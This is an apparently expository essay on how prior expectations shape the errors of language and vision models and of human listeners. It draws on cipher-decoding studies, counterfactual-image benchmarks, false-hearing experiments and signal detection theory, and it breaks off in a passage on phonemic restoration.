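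A more direct test changed one word of a likely sentence to a similar but implausible one. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", "otters" as "others", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Overall, it wrote the expected word more often than the correct one.

When the cipher shifted letters by 10, which is rare on the internet, GPT-4's answers were on average 68 character edits from the correct text, compared with 3 for a shift of 13. Some of its answers were well-known quotations. It decoded a sentence about choosing voices carefully as "We are what we repeatedly do", followed by the rest of that quotation, and a sentence about a professor as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts such answers when the message gives the model little information.

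A shift cipher preserves punctuation and word lengths, so even a message that a model can't decode offers some clues. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The comma is in the right place and the first four words have the right lengths.

The instructions also influenced some answers. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", so a general preference for common words can't explain the error. GPT-4 probably took the idea from the prompt, which was about ciphers.

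Encoding serves as a control because the correct answer is gibberish whether or not the original sentence is likely, so a model can't guess it from its knowledge of English. GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences correctly and 11% of unlikely ones. This gap is much smaller than the one for decoding, although the low scores left less room for a gap. These results suggest that familiar text is somewhat easier to process, but that most of the difference in decoding came from the likelihood of the answer.

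### Writing out each letter

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested what happens when a model decodes one letter at a time and writes down each result before answering. They encoded seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with every alphabet shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32% when it wrote out the letters.

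The pattern of scores allowed them to separate three influences:

- **Noisy reasoning.** If every place that the model counts along the alphabet carries some risk of error, larger shifts should be harder. Accuracy did fall as the shift rose from 1 to 12. It recovered towards 25, where moving one place forward gives the same result as moving 25 places back.
- **Memorisation.** A shift of 13 requires the most counting in either direction, but it is by far the most common on the internet, and accuracy jumped there.
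- **Probability.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of the common words right and 26% of the nonsense strings.

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Memorisation of this kind differs from contextual guessing because, when a model has memorised which letter replaces which, its answers still depend on the message, as the task requires. But the model may be unable to apply the rule to other shifts. In the earlier study, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

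Because GPT-4 wrote down its steps, Prabhakar and colleagues could compare them with its final answers. Each row of this table covers 100 strings:

| Strings | Shift | All letters right in the steps | Final answer right | Wrong steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Common words | 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
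| Nonsense | 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote out all seven letters correctly 16% of the time, both for common words and for nonsense. The 44-point gap in its final answers therefore seems to have arisen mostly when it put the letters together. If errors were independent, it got each letter right about 77% of the time, so a typical attempt had one or two wrong letters. Five or six correct letters are enough to identify "mariner" but give no clue to the rest of "xcbrouw".

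The prior also led GPT-4 to give wrong answers after decoding the letters correctly. With a shift of 4, it correctly wrote out the letters of 21 nonsense strings but then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes S, T, A and Z, then answers "STAY". Final answers can therefore understate how much of an unlikely message a model decoded and overstate how much of a likely one.

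For 19 nonsense strings, GPT-4 gave the right answer after writing out wrong letters, which knowledge of English can't explain. All 19 used a shift of 13, and Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised this cipher well enough to decode the strings directly, without relying on the letters it had written out. Final answers were less accurate than the written steps only in the last row of the table, although Prabhakar and colleagues state that this was generally the case.

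OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a preview version decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. The gap of 45 percentage points is wider than GPT-4's 38, but o1 scored much higher on both kinds of sentence. Boothroyd and Nittrouer's k, which adjusts for the score on the least likely sentences, is about 5.1 for GPT-4 and 4.0 for o1, so by that measure o1 benefited somewhat less from likely text.

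The model also used more "thinking tokens", the hidden text it generates while reasoning, on unlikely sentences. Token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy doesn't. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but the rarer second-letter version took far more tokens.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could still affect a reasoning model. It could bias each piece of text the model generates, or it could make the model more likely to follow a line of reasoning that ends in a plausible answer.

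### Quotations, private data and random strings

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine ciphers, using invented records of the kind people might want to encrypt, such as passport details and police reports. The models had to infer each cipher from three examples. They scored poorly overall, and the two highest scores were 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for o1.

In a smaller comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the records with existing text such as quotations from Shakespeare. All seven models they tested scored higher, by 12 to 20 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 49% to 69%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 29% to 47%.

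The gains from familiar text varied between ciphers in a way that is consistent with Claude using priors. With a shift of 13, Claude decoded 87% of the private records and 91% of the quotations. With a cipher that swaps neighbouring characters, it decoded 13% of the records and 52% of the quotations. With the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter according to a secret key, it decoded 4% of each. Familiar text helped most when Claude could decode part of the message but not all of it. However, most of the scores are multiples of 1/23, so each set probably had only 23 texts, which makes the results for single ciphers imprecise.

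The two kinds of text differ in more than familiarity, since the records are full of names, numbers and unusual punctuation. Claude scored almost the same on short and long records (49% and 48%), so length is probably not the main reason for its gain, but several other models did much worse on long ones. A quotation may also help a model confirm that it has found the right cipher. When Li and colleagues told the models the encryption algorithm, DeepSeek-R1's overall score rose from 26% to 58%, so a large part of its difficulty was identifying the algorithm.

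Exact-match scoring counts some successful decoding as failure. One model turned "Dean holds the passport number A12345678" into a form with separate entries for the number and the holder's name, so it had clearly recovered the information. Another answer kept an officer's name and identification number but changed the position from sergeant to manager and the department from homicide to finance, which looks much more like guessing.

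For *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of random letters. They call a benchmark contamination-resistant if having its questions in the training data gives a model no advantage, and a tester can generate endless new random strings. These are GPT-4o's scores when it was free to write out its reasoning:

| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
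|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Random | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Random | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. This is plausible for a shift of 3, which many tutorials use to explain the Caesar cipher. GPT-4o's ability to encode English with that shift supports the explanation, because it can't guess the answer when encoding. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for shifts of 6 and 9. GPT-4o could not encode English at all with those shifts, yet it still decoded English about twice as often as random text. For those shifts, it probably decoded some letters and used its knowledge of English to supply the rest.

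When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to encode and decode text with a shift of 9 and give only the answer, its average character error rate across the two tasks was higher for English (56%) than for random text (50%). Fluent wrong guesses would have this effect, because a plausible but wrong sentence may share few letters with the right one.

Reasoning models had a different problem with random text. QwQ-32B, an open model, often treated a decoded string as suspect because it wasn't English, then reached its length limit before answering. DeepSeek-R1 also treated the string as suspect in the one example Musawi and Lu tried, but it answered correctly. If a model decodes a string and then rejects it as implausible, a score of zero reflects its expectations about the task more than its ability to decode.

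All of these results come from models released by early 2025, so they don't show whether current reasoning models still decode likely text more accurately than unlikely text. Guo et al., in *All Code, No Thought*, report that models can translate encoded text accurately into English but often reason less accurately in it, and that even frontier models struggle with lesser-known ciphers. A model that can run code can easily avoid the problem. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for each cipher, then ran the programs, and every one gave the correct result for random strings as well as English.

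### Words with jumbled letters

People can often read a word whose middle letters are out of order if the first and last letters stay in place. This slows them down, as Rayner, White and Liversedge indicated in the title of a 2006 paper, "Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres: There Is a Cost". Readers seem to rely mainly on the word's form and to use the rest of the sentence when the form isn't enough.

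Unlike a cipher, a jumbled word can't always be solved from its letters alone. "Casual" and "causal" have the same first and last letters and the same letters between them, so a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which word was jumbled. Using context is therefore part of unscrambling words well, while in a cipher it can only make up for imperfect decoding.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, examined how three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters process scrambled words. They selected words of at least ten letters and scrambled between none and all of the middle letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. Separately, they replaced between none and all of the surrounding words with underscores.

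Their measure uses the model's internal state instead of its answers. At each layer of processing, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. Let x be the list for the original word and y the list for the last piece of the jumbled version. The semantic reconstruction score is the cosine similarity of the two:

score = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A score that rises from layer to layer suggests that the model is recovering the word's meaning.

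By the final layer, the score was close to 1 for words with a quarter of their middle letters jumbled, but only about 0.5 for words with all of them jumbled. Removing context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily jumbled words. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on a word's form and, unlike people, don't turn to context when it is badly disrupted.

This is compatible with the cipher results, because the two kinds of study vary different things. Wei and colleagues removed the surrounding words but left the models' knowledge of English vocabulary intact. Few if any English words other than "relationship" fit "relatinioshp", so a model can identify it without a sentence. The common words in the cipher tests had no surrounding sentence either, and GPT-4 still did far better on them than on nonsense. A model that relies heavily on its knowledge of familiar words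 and much less on the rest of the sentence could produce both results. The tests with Greek and Arabic pages also fit this explanation, since reordering the words hardly affected transcription but scrambling the letters did affect it.

The measure may also miss some effects of context. Wei and colleagues checked it by varying how jumbled the words were and showing that a lower score usually went with a larger change in how the model continued the text. This doesn't establish that the score would detect help from the surrounding sentence. Llama models process text from left to right, so the words after a jumbled word can't affect the model's representation of it, and removing them couldn't change the score. Finally, the study included only real words, so it can't show whether a model would turn an invented word into a familiar one.

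### One cipher, three kinds of text

A test that separates these influences could apply one cipher to likely sentences, unlikely sentences and random strings, using the same letters in all three. With a shift of 4, a set might look like this:

| Kind of text | Hidden text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sentence | most birds can fly | qswx fmvhw ger jpc |
| Unlikely sentence | fly most can birds | jpc qswx ger fmvhw |
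| Random string | sbot nylrc ifm dsa | wfsx rcpvg mjq hwe |

The first two rows contain the same encoded words in a different order, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the order. The third row has the same letters but no familiar words. The tester would need many such sets, with both common and rare shifts, and should prevent the model from running code. The instructions should say that some texts are nonsense and that the model must not correct them. Scoring each letter as well as the whole text avoids exaggerating small differences.

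Some possible results, with invented figures for the share of letters decoded correctly, are:

| Likely | Unlikely | Random | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | The model applies the rule whatever the text. A harder test or a count of thinking tokens might still reveal a difference. |
| 98% | 97% | 80% | Familiar words help, but their order adds little. |
| 98% | 82% | 80% | A likely order of words helps, but familiar words add little by themselves. |
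| 60% | 60% | 60% | The model applies the rule poorly and gains nothing from its knowledge of English. |
| 7% | 7% | 7% | The answers match the hidden text about as often as unrelated English would. If they are fluent, they are guesses. |

In the second and third rows, the scores alone can't show how familiar text helps. The model may decode familiar words more accurately, as Reicher's readers identified letters better inside words, or it may decode every text equally badly and fill the gaps by guessing. Asking it to write out each letter first would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that guesses can get letters wrong and still give the right final answer.

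The tester can also encode pairs such as "a bridge of their own" and "a bridge of their owl". With a shift of 13, the last words become "bja" and "bjy". A model that confuses the final letters at random should mistake each word for the other about equally often, while one that relies on its prior will mostly turn "owl" into "own". Giving credit only when both answers are right removes any benefit from always choosing the more likely word.

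## Input that contradicts expectation

When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", the error was informative because the rest of the sentence predicted that particular wrong word. A tester can try to provoke such errors by choosing inputs that support one answer when expectation strongly favours another.

### Hearing "sheep" for "sheath"

People listening in noise often report an expected word when the speaker said a similar-sounding one. Hearing researchers call this false hearing, especially when the listener is confident. Failes and Sommers (2022), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Investigate an Activation-Based Account of False Hearing*, describe an earlier experiment by Sommers and colleagues, in which noise covered the last word of each sentence. Younger and older adults reported the word and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. There were three kinds of sentence:

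| Condition | Example | What the earlier words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | He was thinking about the sheep | No particular word |
| Helpful | The shepherd watched his sheep | The correct word |
| Misleading | The shepherd watched his sheath | A wrong word that sounds similar |

The neutral sentences work like the unpredictable ones in the Speech Perception in Noise test, and the helpful sentences work like the predictable ones. The misleading sentences can also be used to measure how much context can hinder a listener.

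Older people usually hear less well, which could make them depend more on context even if they weighed it the same way younger people do. The experimenters therefore adjusted the noise for each person so that everyone got about half the neutral sentences right. They also warned participants that some sentences would mislead them, and played three misleading sentences for every helpful one.

Older adults still reported the expected word for 50% of the misleading sentences, and younger adults for 39%. Older adults were also more likely to be completely confident in such an error (16% compared with 4%).

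Even a listener who fully accounted for the warning might have made some of these errors. A quarter of the predictive sentences ended with the expected word, and the rest ended with one of many similar-sounding words, such as "sheath", "sheet" or "heap" in place of "sheep". If there were ten such words, all equally likely, each would have a probability of 7.5%, compared with 25% for "sheep". A listener who could not tell the words apart would therefore still do best to answer "sheep".

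Failes and Sommers tracked the eyes of 23 younger and 19 older adults who chose among four pictures. While listening to "She put the toys in the fox", for example, participants saw a box, a fox, a key and a paw. Before the last word began, both groups looked more and more at the box, at about the same rate. Once the word had started, younger adults looked less at the box and more at the fox, while older adults looked even more at the box.

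After a misleading sentence, the estimated odds of choosing the expected picture were about even for younger adults and four to one for older adults. The study used equal numbers of helpful and misleading sentences, so the earlier words did not help predict whether the answer was "box" or "fox". Someone who knew this and heard none of the word would have chosen the expected picture at most about half the time, and someone who heard part of the word would have done so less often. Older adults chose it much more often than that, probably because they kept relying on expectations that work outside the laboratory.

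Failes and Sommers attribute the age difference to a declining ability to suppress an expected word. They tried to match the groups by playing louder noise to the younger adults, but the younger adults still did better on the neutral sentences. Part of the difference could therefore be due to what each group heard.

Van Os and colleagues argue that such errors can result from weighing the evidence rationally. Older adults have more experience of language to base expectations on and may have learned to trust their hearing less, so under Bayes' rule they should give context more weight. A general failure of suppression should cause errors on all speech sounds alike, whereas rational weighing should cause more errors on sounds that noise hides more easily, such as the short burst of a "p" or "t". Van Os and colleagues found that mishearing depended on how perceptible the sound was, which supports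 their account but doesn't rule out a contribution from weaker suppression.

The confidence ratings are also compatible with the rational account. When older adults chose the expected picture after a misleading sentence, their average confidence was about 3.9 on a five-point scale. Failes and Sommers's estimates imply an average of only about 3.3 when older adults correctly chose the unexpected picture. A listener who trusts context should be surer of an expected word than of an unexpected one, because context supports the expected word and counts against the other. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a person heard the word clearly.

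### Animals with an extra leg

The equivalent of "sheath" for a vision-language model is a counterfactual image, which shows a familiar thing altered to contradict what is usually true. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created such images of animals, logos, flags and other subjects for *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their benchmark, VLMBias, also includes grids in which one cell breaks a pattern, so the expectation comes from the rest of the image instead of common knowledge.

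They first gave five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, a set of 66 unaltered images. All five identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the main test.

| Subject | Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% |
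| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or shapes changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 51% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |

The average score across subjects was 17%, and 76% of all answers matched the expected one. The 17% is slightly too high because the illusions included unaltered versions. Counting only the altered illusions, on which the models scored 24%, lowers the overall average to 13%.

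Recognising the subject seems to have caused many of the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. But the share of other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so only about half of the answers that stopped matching expectation became correct. The models may have both strongly favoured the usual number and had trouble counting the parts.

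Some of the images were hard for people too. When Vo and colleagues gave people limited time, human accuracy ranged from about 45% to 96%.

Models released in 2026 do much better. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* reports VLMBias scores of 80.6% for the April version of Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% in the original study. The 17% average is therefore out of date, though the best of these models still gets about a fifth of the questions wrong.

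Some of the improvement could come from training on similar pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. The gains on the benchmark's other subjects were smaller and less consistent. A higher total score may therefore come more from practice with particular kinds of alteration than from a general shift towards relying on the image.

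### Pairs that differ only in a count

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate the effect of expectation from ordinary difficulty with counting. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures in 17 categories, from mammals to currency symbols. The two pictures in a pair differ only in the number of some part, so a rabbit might have two ears in one and four in the other. They kept most of the counts small and checked each pair by eye.

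The test covered 14 open models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures.

Each question had four options, including the correct count and the usual one. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, compared with the third expected if errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Results were similar when the models had to supply the number themselves, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% giving the usual count.

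People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores come from majority votes by 25 people, so individuals probably scored lower. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Individual scores were probably well above 70%, because participants first had to pass a qualifying test.

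Six of the ten pictures in that qualifying test were altered, so participants knew before they started that the counts might be unusual. The models weren't prepared in this way. This may be why a warning about altered images made almost no difference to people's scores (97.8% with the warning) but raised the models' average to 53.8%. The comparison is fairer with the warning, and people still score 44 points higher.

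Stronger expectations also seem to cause more errors. The models gave the usual count for 73% of altered pictures of bugs but only 9% of altered pictures of houses. Insects have six legs almost by definition, whereas a cottage with three chimneys is just uncommon. Some of this difference could come from difficulty with counting, since insects have many thin legs and accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

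Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part was missing and 22–36% of the time when there were extra parts. Some of this difference is reasonable. In ordinary photographs, one of a cat's legs is often hidden behind another, so a picture that shows three legs is weak evidence that the cat has only three. A picture that clearly shows five legs is much harder to reconcile with a normal cat.

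The results hardly changed when the question used a general term, such as "animal", instead of the subject's name, such as "parrot". The expectation must therefore come mainly from recognising the subject in the picture. The rest of the parrot acts as context for its legs, whereas in false hearing the misleading information comes from outside the word being tested.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to make the models rely more on the counted parts. The table gives the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points.

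| Change | Correct answers | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some images are altered | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allowing step-by-step reasoning (four models) | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts (14 models) | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes as a model computes its answer. In the two models whose attention was measured, the altered region received more attention when the answer was correct, by 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% in Gemma-3-4B. The added attention may have produced the correct answers, or some alterations may have been more conspicuous, so that they both drew more attention and were easier to count.

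Increasing attention artificially is a better test. It adds no information to the image, so any answers it corrects must depend on evidence the model already had. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activations contain some of the evidence that their answers fail to reflect. The results give this limited support. A gain of 3.3 points is about 18 of 554 pictures, or roughly one error in 15. The researchers also chose the best of 12 settings for each model by its results on the test pictures, which exaggerates the gain. In the remaining errors, the models may have extracted evidence that this method failed to bring out, or they may never have extracted it.

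### Large words made of small ones

An image can also contain two contradictory messages. ASCII art forms pictures or large letters out of typed characters, so the word "BAD" can appear in large letters made up of the words "GOOD" and "NICE". In *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) drew 100 negative words in large letters made from seven kinds of small characters and asked models whether each image's emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral. None of the small characters had a negative meaning, so an answer of "negative" suggested that the model had recognised the large word.

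The table shows how often three of the five models answered "negative":

| Small characters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100% | 84% | 40% |
| Symbols such as $ and # | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive emojis | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Lines from hopeful poems | 0% | 0% | 0% |

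Wang and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise text over visual shape, and more so when the text is richer in meaning. The results for GPT-4o mostly fit this conclusion. It recognised every word made of meaningless symbols, but it answered "positive" for 84% of the words made of poetry. The other models, including the two not shown, scored zero even with symbols, which have no meaning to conflict with the large word. They did much better with positive emojis. These models' failures may come more from trouble seeing a large shape made of separate characters than from a conflict between two meanings.

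Shrinking the images helped separate the two explanations for GPT-4o. On a subset of 20 words made of poetry, its accuracy rose from zero at the standard size to 90% at a third of the width and height, where people struggle to read the individual characters. It recognised at least 95% of the words made of symbols at every size, so it could see the large shapes even at the standard size. Readable text evidently interfered, but it didn't have to contradict the large word to do so, because GPT-4o also did badly when the small characters were random letters.

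The question about tone also has a weakness, because an image that contains lines of hopeful poetry can reasonably be called positive, even if the lines are arranged to spell an insult. The models' brief explanations suggest that they usually missed the large word, but asking them to read it would have been a more direct test. All five models are at least a year and a half old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

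### How much evidence an unusual answer needs

As with the faintly printed "salty", it isn't always a mistake to follow expectation over the input. Suppose that there are 99 four-legged dogs for every five-legged one, which greatly overstates how common five-legged dogs are. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a dog in an image has five legs:

P(five | image) / P(four | image) = [P(image | five) / P(image | four)] × (1/99)

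The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the image favours five legs. An observer should answer "five" only if the image is more than 99 times as likely with five legs as with four.

A glimpse in poor light won't provide enough evidence to outweigh a strong expectation that a dog has four legs. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 dogs have five legs and the rest have four, and that a glimpse suggests the right number 90% of the time in either case. When the glimpse suggests five, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. That is too low to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1, so the observer should still answer "four". Someone who always trusts the glimpse will get 9,000 dogs right, while someone who always answers "four" will get 9,900 right, despite being wrong about every five-legged dog.

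On a test where half the dogs have five legs, the same two strategies score 90% and 50%. A conflict test penalises a habit that works well on ordinary dogs. CounterCount has equal numbers of ordinary and altered questions, but a model that answers each question separately can't learn this from the test. The question is itself a hint that the picture may be altered, though, since people seldom ask how many legs a normal-looking dog has.

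A clear photograph should also overcome a very strong prior. If three independent details are each 5 times likelier with five legs than with four, together they favor five legs by 125 to 1 (5³), which outweighs prior odds of 99 to 1 against. More details would outweigh much longer odds. Rational caution could therefore explain answering "sheep" in loud noise, but it does little to justify missing a fifth leg that is clearly visible.

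A wrong answer to a clear picture can still arise in different ways. Let L be the likelihood ratio that a model extracts from the picture, and let w be the weight that it gives to this evidence. The model answers "five" if

L^w > 99

A weight of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. With a weight of 0.5, the model needs a likelihood ratio above 9,801 (99²) to report the extra leg. Suppose one model extracts evidence of 5,000 to 1 but gives it a weight of 0.5, while another extracts evidence of 50 to 1 and weighs it correctly. Both will answer "four", although the first detected the extra leg and discounted it, while the second barely detected it.

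A conflict test measures how much influence the input has relative to the prior. This result combines the quality of the evidence with the tendency to favour one answer, so a tester must measure the two separately to find the cause of an error. Signal detection analysis is designed to do this. Existing results suggest that both poor evidence and favouring one answer contribute to errors. In VLMBias, removing the background made the models less likely to give the expected answer but also led to many other counting errors. In CounterCount, increasing attention recovered a few correct answers without adding any evidence.

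Conflict tests also can't show whether a model uses the input on ordinary items. Claude Sonnet 5 might count the parts in every picture but give the usual number whenever its count seems implausible. Or it might skip the counting whenever it recognises the subject, unless something looks odd. Either way, it would answer that a normal dog has four legs, and would get some altered pictures right and others wrong. Giving credit only when the answers to both pictures in a matched pair are right doesn't solve this, because an extra leg could make the model process the altered picture differently from the ordinary one.

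### When context should decide

Sometimes the input favours neither answer. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, so a recording of "Please add the flour to my shopping list" has a likelihood ratio of 1. By Bayes' rule, the choice should depend entirely on the prior. A good listener writes "flour" after a conversation about baking and "flower" after one about gifts. *HearInContext* (Gao, Tian and Suo, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether speech recognition models make such choices correctly.

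Their benchmark has 3,764 cases in Mandarin and English, all with synthetic speech. Each recording fits at least two words that sound alike, and each case comes with a conversation that supports one of them. The model receives the recording in four conditions: without any conversation, with one that implies the right word but doesn't mention it, with one that names it, and with an unrelated one. These are the English results for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open speech recognition model, before and after further training:

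| Conversation supplied | Original model | Trained without unrelated conversations | Trained with some unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 44.3% | 44.2% |
| Implies the word | 73.7% | 88.1% | 85.1% |
| Names the word | 90.8% | not reported | 96.7% |
| Unrelated | 41.4% | 37.1% | 41.4% |

Without a conversation, no model could score much above 50%, because the same recording has a different correct answer in each case. The original model's 44.0% is therefore close to the limit, and its 73.7% when the conversation implied the word shows that it used the conversation. Its higher score when the conversation named the word is weaker evidence of understanding, since the model could match the sound to a word in the text.

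Training on conversations that imply the right word improved the model's use of relevant context but also made irrelevant context more harmful. When Gao and colleagues made unrelated conversations a tenth of the training examples, the model kept most of the gain, and its score with unrelated conversations returned to the original 41.4%.

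## Separating detection from the tendency to give an answer

If every dog in a test has five legs, a model that misses the fifth leg and one that detects it but discounts it can give the same answers. A tester can separate the two faults by adding ordinary dogs and counting how often the model reports a fifth leg on each kind of dog. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, uses these counts to measure separately how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of input and how readily the observer gives a particular answer.

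### Hits and false alarms

Suppose the question for each picture in a test is "Does this dog have an extra leg?" The hit rate, H, is the share of altered pictures that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of ordinary pictures that do. The theory assumes that each picture gives the observer some evidence for an extra leg. The amount varies from picture to picture and follows a bell-shaped normal curve, with the same spread for both kinds of picture but a higher average for the altered ones. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

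Let the average ordinary picture provide zero evidence, the average altered picture d' standard deviations more, and let the threshold be t. Then

z(F) = −t

z(H) = d' − t

Here z(p) is the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from its average, that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Subtracting one line from the other removes the threshold and leaves the sensitivity:

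d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = t − d'/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A positive c means the observer needs a lot of evidence to say "yes", and a negative c means the observer needs little. An observer who answers without looking has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d' is zero no matter how often they say "yes".

The following table compares two observers:

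| Observer | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy if half the pictures are altered | Accuracy if 90% are altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% | 84% |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 74% | 93% |

The two observers separate the pictures almost equally well, but the lenient observer scores 10 points lower on one test and 9 points higher on the other. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in a vision-language model that inspects damaged buildings. If a benchmark contains many buildings that deserve a red rating, a model can raise its accuracy by giving that rating more often, without getting better at telling which buildings deserve it.

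Models with nearly equal accuracy can also have opposite tendencies. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two small models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had to decide when to use a software tool. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma-2-9b seldom used the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples.

Correcting for guessing, with F as the guess rate, would give a score of (H − F)/(1 − F), which is 0.81 for the balanced observer and 0.96 for the lenient one. This correction assumes that detection is all or nothing, so a more lenient threshold raises the score as if detection had improved. To check which theory fits, a tester can ask for confidence ratings and plot H against F at each level of confidence. All-or-nothing detection predicts a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a curve. The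 area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and under the assumptions of signal detection theory, d' = √2 × z(AUC).

These formulas help with the question that conflict tests left open. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 counted correctly on 96.9% of the ordinary pictures and 47.5% of the altered ones. Treating any unusual count as a report of an alteration gives an H of at least 0.475 and an F of at most 0.031, so d' is at least 1.8. An observer with that sensitivity and a neutral criterion would classify about 82% of each kind correctly. Much of the model's difficulty with altered pictures could therefore come from a strict criterion. But the same rates would result if the model easily detected half the alterations and got no information about the other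 half, and in that case a lower criterion wouldn't help.

A strict criterion may also be the right one. By Bayes' rule, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln(ordinary pictures / altered pictures) / d'

If there are 99 four-legged dogs for every five-legged one and d' is 2, the c that maximizes accuracy is about 2.3. An observer who uses it will be right about 99% of the time but will report only a tenth of the extra legs.

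### Noise over a speech sound, or in place of it

Arthur Samuel's experiments on phonemic restoration, published in 1981, show what a second kind of trial can add. A phoneme is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sour". According to *Phonemic Restoration*, a teaching page from DePaul University, in 1970 Warren replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough or a tone. Listeners reported still hearing the "s", and they misjudged where in the word the cough or tone occurred.

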